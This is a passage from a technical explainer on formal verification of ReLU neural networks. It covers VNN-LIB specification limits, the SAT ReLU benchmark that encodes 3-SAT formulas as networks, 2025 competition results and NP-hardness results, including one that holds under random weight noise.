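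The grammar has no quantifiers either. A query can still express a claim about every x by describing a counterexample. It can't express the claim that for every x there is a y with some property, because a counterexample would be an x for which every y fails, and an assertion can't range over every y. Daggitt and colleagues exclude such claims from their compiler because neither VNN-LIB nor the solvers support them.

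A finite list of candidates can sometimes replace "there is". Suppose the claim is that every x between 0 and 1 has some y within 0.1 of it. The five candidates 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough. A counterexample would then be an x more than 0.1 from all five. If x and y each consist of five numbers, the same spacing requires 3,125 candidates. When the property involves a network that takes y as an input, each candidate may also need its own copy of the network.

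Another approach is to supply a function that chooses y, as stability proofs for neural controllers do. The original claim is that for every state there is an action that lowers V. The trained controller chooses the action, so the proof only has to show that this action lowers V in every state. If the proof fails, the original claim might still be true, because a different controller might choose actions that lower V.

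VNN-LIB also can't describe how likely each input is, so an engineer can't use it to require that a network err on at most one input in a thousand. Branch and bound can give a partial answer when all inputs in a box are equally likely. If the verifier has proved the property on smaller boxes that fill 97% of the box's volume, a random input satisfies it with a probability of at least 97%. Photographs, however, aren't spread evenly over all possible pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues think neural networks would benefit from a language for probabilistic properties and point to ProbCompCert, an early project in this direction.

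Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add derivatives of networks to the format. Derivatives would help with continuous-time controllers, where the stability condition contains the gradient of V.

### How the format affects the bounds

The format can also affect how tight a solver's bounds are. When someone merges two copies of a network into one file, the solver can't detect that the halves are identical unless it compares the weights. It then calculates bounds for each half separately, which takes extra time. It also relaxes their ReLUs separately, so the bounds on the difference are as loose as in the two-copy queries for global robustness.

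Relaxing ReLUs separately can prevent a proof of monotonicity. For max(0, x) with two inputs x ≤ x′ between −1 and 1, separate relaxations allow the first output to exceed the second by up to 0.5. A solver that pairs the two ReLUs can use the fact that ReLU never decreases, which lowers this bound to exactly 0. Monotonicity requires a bound of at most 0, and equal inputs already give a difference of 0, so any looseness in the bound blocks the proof.

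A poor translation can create the same looseness even when the property needs no comparison. Suppose a specification asks for an input a with f(a) > 0.4 and f(a) < 0.1. The answer is "unsatisfiable" for every network, because f(a) can't be both. But if a compiler creates a new copy of f each time the specification mentions it, there are two outputs. If f is max(0, a) on the same interval, the triangle at a = 0 allows one output to be 0.45 and the other to be 0.05, so the solver has to split. Daggitt and colleagues therefore look for copies whose inputs must be equal and merge them. They warn that each unnecessary copy can increase the solving time exponentially.

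In version 2.0, `equal-to` gives the solver the information that a merged file hides. If both inputs range over the same box, bounds on one copy's neurons also hold for the other, so the solver can calculate them once, which mainly saves time. To get tighter limits on the difference, the solver must also bound matching neurons as pairs. `isomorphic-to` shows which neurons match, but the weights differ, so bounds on one network may not hold for the other.

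Roy and colleagues expect these declarations to make solvers drastically more efficient, but they report no measurements and name no solver that already uses the declarations for this purpose. They say only that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to supporting the standard.

Solvers can get these tighter bounds without the new format. ITNE, for instance, takes one network and creates the second copy itself, so it has the matching between their neurons from the start. But ITNE was built for global robustness, and a user would have to adapt it to make a different comparison. With `equal-to`, a general verifier could recognise copies in any query.

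A richer format can also make bounds looser if the solver handles it badly. In the LinearizeNN example, the extra layers let bound propagation cancel 2x against 2x. Version 2.0 makes those layers unnecessary, but a solver that bounds the two sides of the new assertion separately gets a range of −2 to 2 again. To keep the exact result, the solver has to turn the assertion back into network layers or carry the linear expressions into the comparison.

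## Logic puzzles written as network queries

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark by translating logic puzzles into networks. The query needs only two simple comparisons, but it is hard to prove. Monotonicity, by contrast, was awkward to state in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, but the best verifier proved it easily once it was stated. No known method can solve some logic puzzles of the type used in SAT ReLU, so the translation helps to distinguish failures caused by loose bounds from problems that are hard for any verifier.

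The puzzles are 3-SAT formulas. A formula is a list of clauses over variables that can be true or false. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is quick, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments.

### From clauses to ReLUs

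Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x₂" becomes 1 − x₂. The example clause is false only if x₁, 1 − x₂ and x₃ are all 0. The ReLU

max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

returns 1 in that case and 0 for every other assignment. The network computes one such penalty for each clause and subtracts their sum from 1 to get its first output, y₁. For inputs of 0 and 1, y₁ is 1 if every clause is true and at most 0 otherwise.

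The input set is the box [0, 1]ⁿ, which also contains fractions. To exclude them, the network computes

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

for each variable. This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above ½, so it is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and it is zero only at those two values. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these distances. The query asks for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and any such input is a satisfying assignment.

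Kaulen and colleagues don't give the weights of the benchmark's networks, but this construction fits their description of c + 2v hidden neurons in one layer, for c clauses and v variables. It needs one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable, because x itself has to pass through a ReLU, which leaves it unchanged. The actual weights may differ, since Manino adapted ReLU constructions that Katz and colleagues had published with Reluplex.

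### Every variable at one half

The value 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper side of its triangle is ((2x − 1) + 1)/2 = x. The relaxed ReLU can therefore return x, and the distance x − max(0, 2x − 1) can be zero for every x between 0 and 1, so the relaxation doesn't force a variable to be true or false.

When every variable is ½, every literal is also ½, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and every penalty is 0. The relaxation therefore allows y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 at this point. This holds for any formula, so one pass with the triangle relaxation can never prove a formula unsatisfiable.

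The relaxation can fail even when the margin is not small. Suppose each clause has three different variables, and consider y₁ − y₂, which reaches 1 if the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding any input to the nearest assignment makes some clause false. Before rounding, each literal in that clause equals its variable's distance from its rounded value, so the clause's penalty is at least 1 minus the sum of the three distances. Hence y₁ is at most that sum, which is at most y₂, so y₁ − y₂ never exceeds 0, but the relaxation still allows it to reach 1.

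Splitting a variable's range at ½ lets the verifier represent its distance to the nearer of 0 and 1 exactly. On the lower half, the ReLU outputs 0 and the distance is x, so y₂ ≤ 0 forces x to be 0. On the upper half, the distance is 1 − x, so the same constraint forces x to be 1. Each split fixes the variable's value in both branches, and branch and bound becomes a search through 0/1 assignments.

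The search can often stop before it has decided every variable. For example, take three variables and all eight possible clauses that use all three, so every assignment makes exactly one clause false. Cuts on x₁ and x₂ produce four cases. In the case where both are 0, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" requires x₃ ≥ 1, while "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" requires x₃ ≤ 0. These linear bounds contradict each other, so the verifier can close the case without cutting x₃. The other three cases work the same way.

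This argument uses both output constraints at once. In the piece where all three variables are at most ½, y₁ reaches 1 at (½, ½, ½) and y₂ reaches 0 at (0, 0, 0), so even exact bounds on each output separately would not exclude a counterexample. A verifier that bounds the outputs separately can instead cut each variable at ¼ and ¾ and discard the middle part, because y₂ is at least ¼ there. This requires twice as many cuts per variable.

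### Results in 2025

Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. His main aim was to test verifiers for bugs, which is easier when the right answers are known in advance. The 2025 competition gave these results:

| Tool | Unsatisfiable formulas proved | Satisfiable formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 |
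| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 |

SobolBox, which samples inputs, found 10 satisfying assignments and proved nothing. The organisers penalised 33 of its answers, all of them on satisfiable formulas.

PyRAT found every satisfying assignment within half a second of starting up, but it failed to prove unsatisfiability for 41 formulas. Three other tools proved it for all 41, so the failures came from PyRAT's bounds or splitting rules rather than the difficulty of the formulas. α,β-CROWN took 6 to 7 seconds per formula, including 6 for start-up. These formulas are evidently far from the hardest 3-SAT instances.

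The successful tools may not have relied on splitting inputs. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers (programs built for such formulas). When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, the tool records the cause as a new clause to avoid the same contradiction elsewhere. α,β-CROWN can pass small networks to a mixed-integer solver, but Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether it did so here.

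### What NP-hardness rules out

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies such a property is NP-complete. The translation from 3-SAT takes little time and produces a network of about the same size as the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every query would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. That would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most researchers believe this is false.

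So no relaxation computable in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the query's size) closes the gap on all queries unless P = NP. Even a relaxation whose upper limit on y₁ − y₂ was always less than 1 above the true maximum would decide satisfiability, because the limit would be below 1 for every unsatisfiable formula and at least 1 for every satisfiable one.

The convex barriers don't explain this difficulty, because the network has only one hidden layer and a joint relaxation of all its ReLUs is exact. When y₂ is 0, that relaxation allows only mixtures of true-or-false assignments. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every such assignment gives y₁ ≤ 0, and so does every mixture of them. But computing this relaxation also decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

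A better splitting rule can't always help. When branch and bound finishes, its list of closed pieces is a proof that someone else can check, assuming the bounds on each piece are quick to recompute. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short list of this kind, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

All of these results concern the whole class of queries. For any single formula, a program with the answer stored in it is trivially fast, so a timeout on one query can't show that the query is hard in this sense. But finding a tighter relaxation for a single query does show that the original relaxation was loose, as with the two identical ReLUs that cancel under a joint relaxation.

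### Random noise on the weights

In the network above, the upper side of the triangle coincides exactly with x, and a small change to a weight would break this. The hard queries may depend on such coincidences and become easy if a little noise is added. Similarly, the simplex method can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but is fast on average once small random changes are made to them. This result comes from smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the problem, random noise perturbs it, and the running time is averaged over the perturbations.

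*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification remains hard in the worst case even with random noise in the network's parameters. The proof can't simply add noise to the network above, because a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one may differ there by a single false clause. That clause changes the output by only 1, and the combined effect of noise on thousands of weights could hide the change.

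Soltanalian starts instead from a theorem by Johan Håstad. It implies that even distinguishing formulas whose clauses can all be true from formulas in which every assignment makes at least 10% of the clauses false is NP-hard. A new network with a single output then uses four ReLUs per clause:

- For each of the three literals ℓ, it adds ⅔ of max(0, ℓ − ½).
- It subtracts max(0, L − ⅓), where L is the average of the three literals.

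When every input is 0 or 1, each true clause adds ⅓ to the output and each false clause adds 0. Fractional inputs never give a higher output than the nearest assignment, so the network needs no second output. If the formula has m clauses and the best assignment leaves u of them false, the maximum output is (m − u)/3. The triangle relaxation gives a maximum of m/3 for every formula, even when the clauses can't all be true together.

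The maximum is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others. The threshold is halfway between these values, with a margin of m/60 on each side. Soltanalian adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to weights between −1 and 1. On average, the noise moves the output by no more than about 0.009m, roughly half the margin. It changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for the smallest formulas in the proof, those with 64 clauses.

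The theorem therefore implies that, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, no verifier can always be correct and have a polynomial running time, averaged over the noise, for every starting network. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist nearly as much as they doubt that P = NP.

A numerical test illustrates why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of a small network and measured the noise level at which the proof's safety condition still held in half of the trials. That level stayed at about 0.0011 when the margin grew with the number of copies, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one copy contained the logical contradiction.

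The result comes from a single-author technical report. The author acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore and check the proof and to draft the text. Independent checking would be worthwhile, although the formula for the maximum agreed with an exact solver on 18 random test formulas.

### Are trained networks worst cases?

These theorems may not apply to practical networks, since nobody trains a collision avoidance network to encode 3-SAT. Soltanalian doesn't claim that they predict running times on trained networks. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast algorithms for monotone networks, special architectures, networks with a fixed number of inputs or few unstable neurons, and networks whose training creates large margins.

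The difficulty of a query depends heavily on the number of inputs. With one hidden layer, the largest output over a box always occurs at a corner of the box or at a point where enough creases and sides of the box meet. For a network with three inputs and 32 ReLUs, Soltanalian found the exact maximum by trying all 8,436 combinations of three creases or sides. Ten inputs and the same number of ReLUs would give about 16 billion combinations. ACAS Xu, with five inputs, is close to the easy end, and local robustness queries on small boxes often leave few neurons unstable. Global properties of image classifiers have neither advantage, so the engineer's reply is weakest for these properties, which most need a new method.

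A network can also be hard to verify without looking like logic. Soltanalian points out that if a network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, its maximum over the unit box equals the graph's largest cut. This is the greatest number of edges that can run between two groups when the graph's points are split between them, and computing it is NP-hard. A network that compares many pairs of inputs is a plausible design, though this does not show that training produces hard instances.

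Software verification offers some encouragement, because worst-case theory alone would have been a poor guide to how useful it is. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note that software verification is undecidable in general, which is worse than NP-hard, yet engineers routinely use verifiers to find bugs in industrial code or prove that there are none. But success on one type of program doesn't carry over to another. The researchers ran eight software verifiers on 912 neural network programs in C, including 96 built from SAT ReLU networks, and the verifiers gave correct answers to 11% on average and wrong answers to 3%.

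Running times on trained networks don't settle the question either. Liao and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN completed few extra proofs when given much longer time limits. Exponential hardness would produce such slow progress, but so would loose bounds on a problem that a better relaxation could solve quickly.
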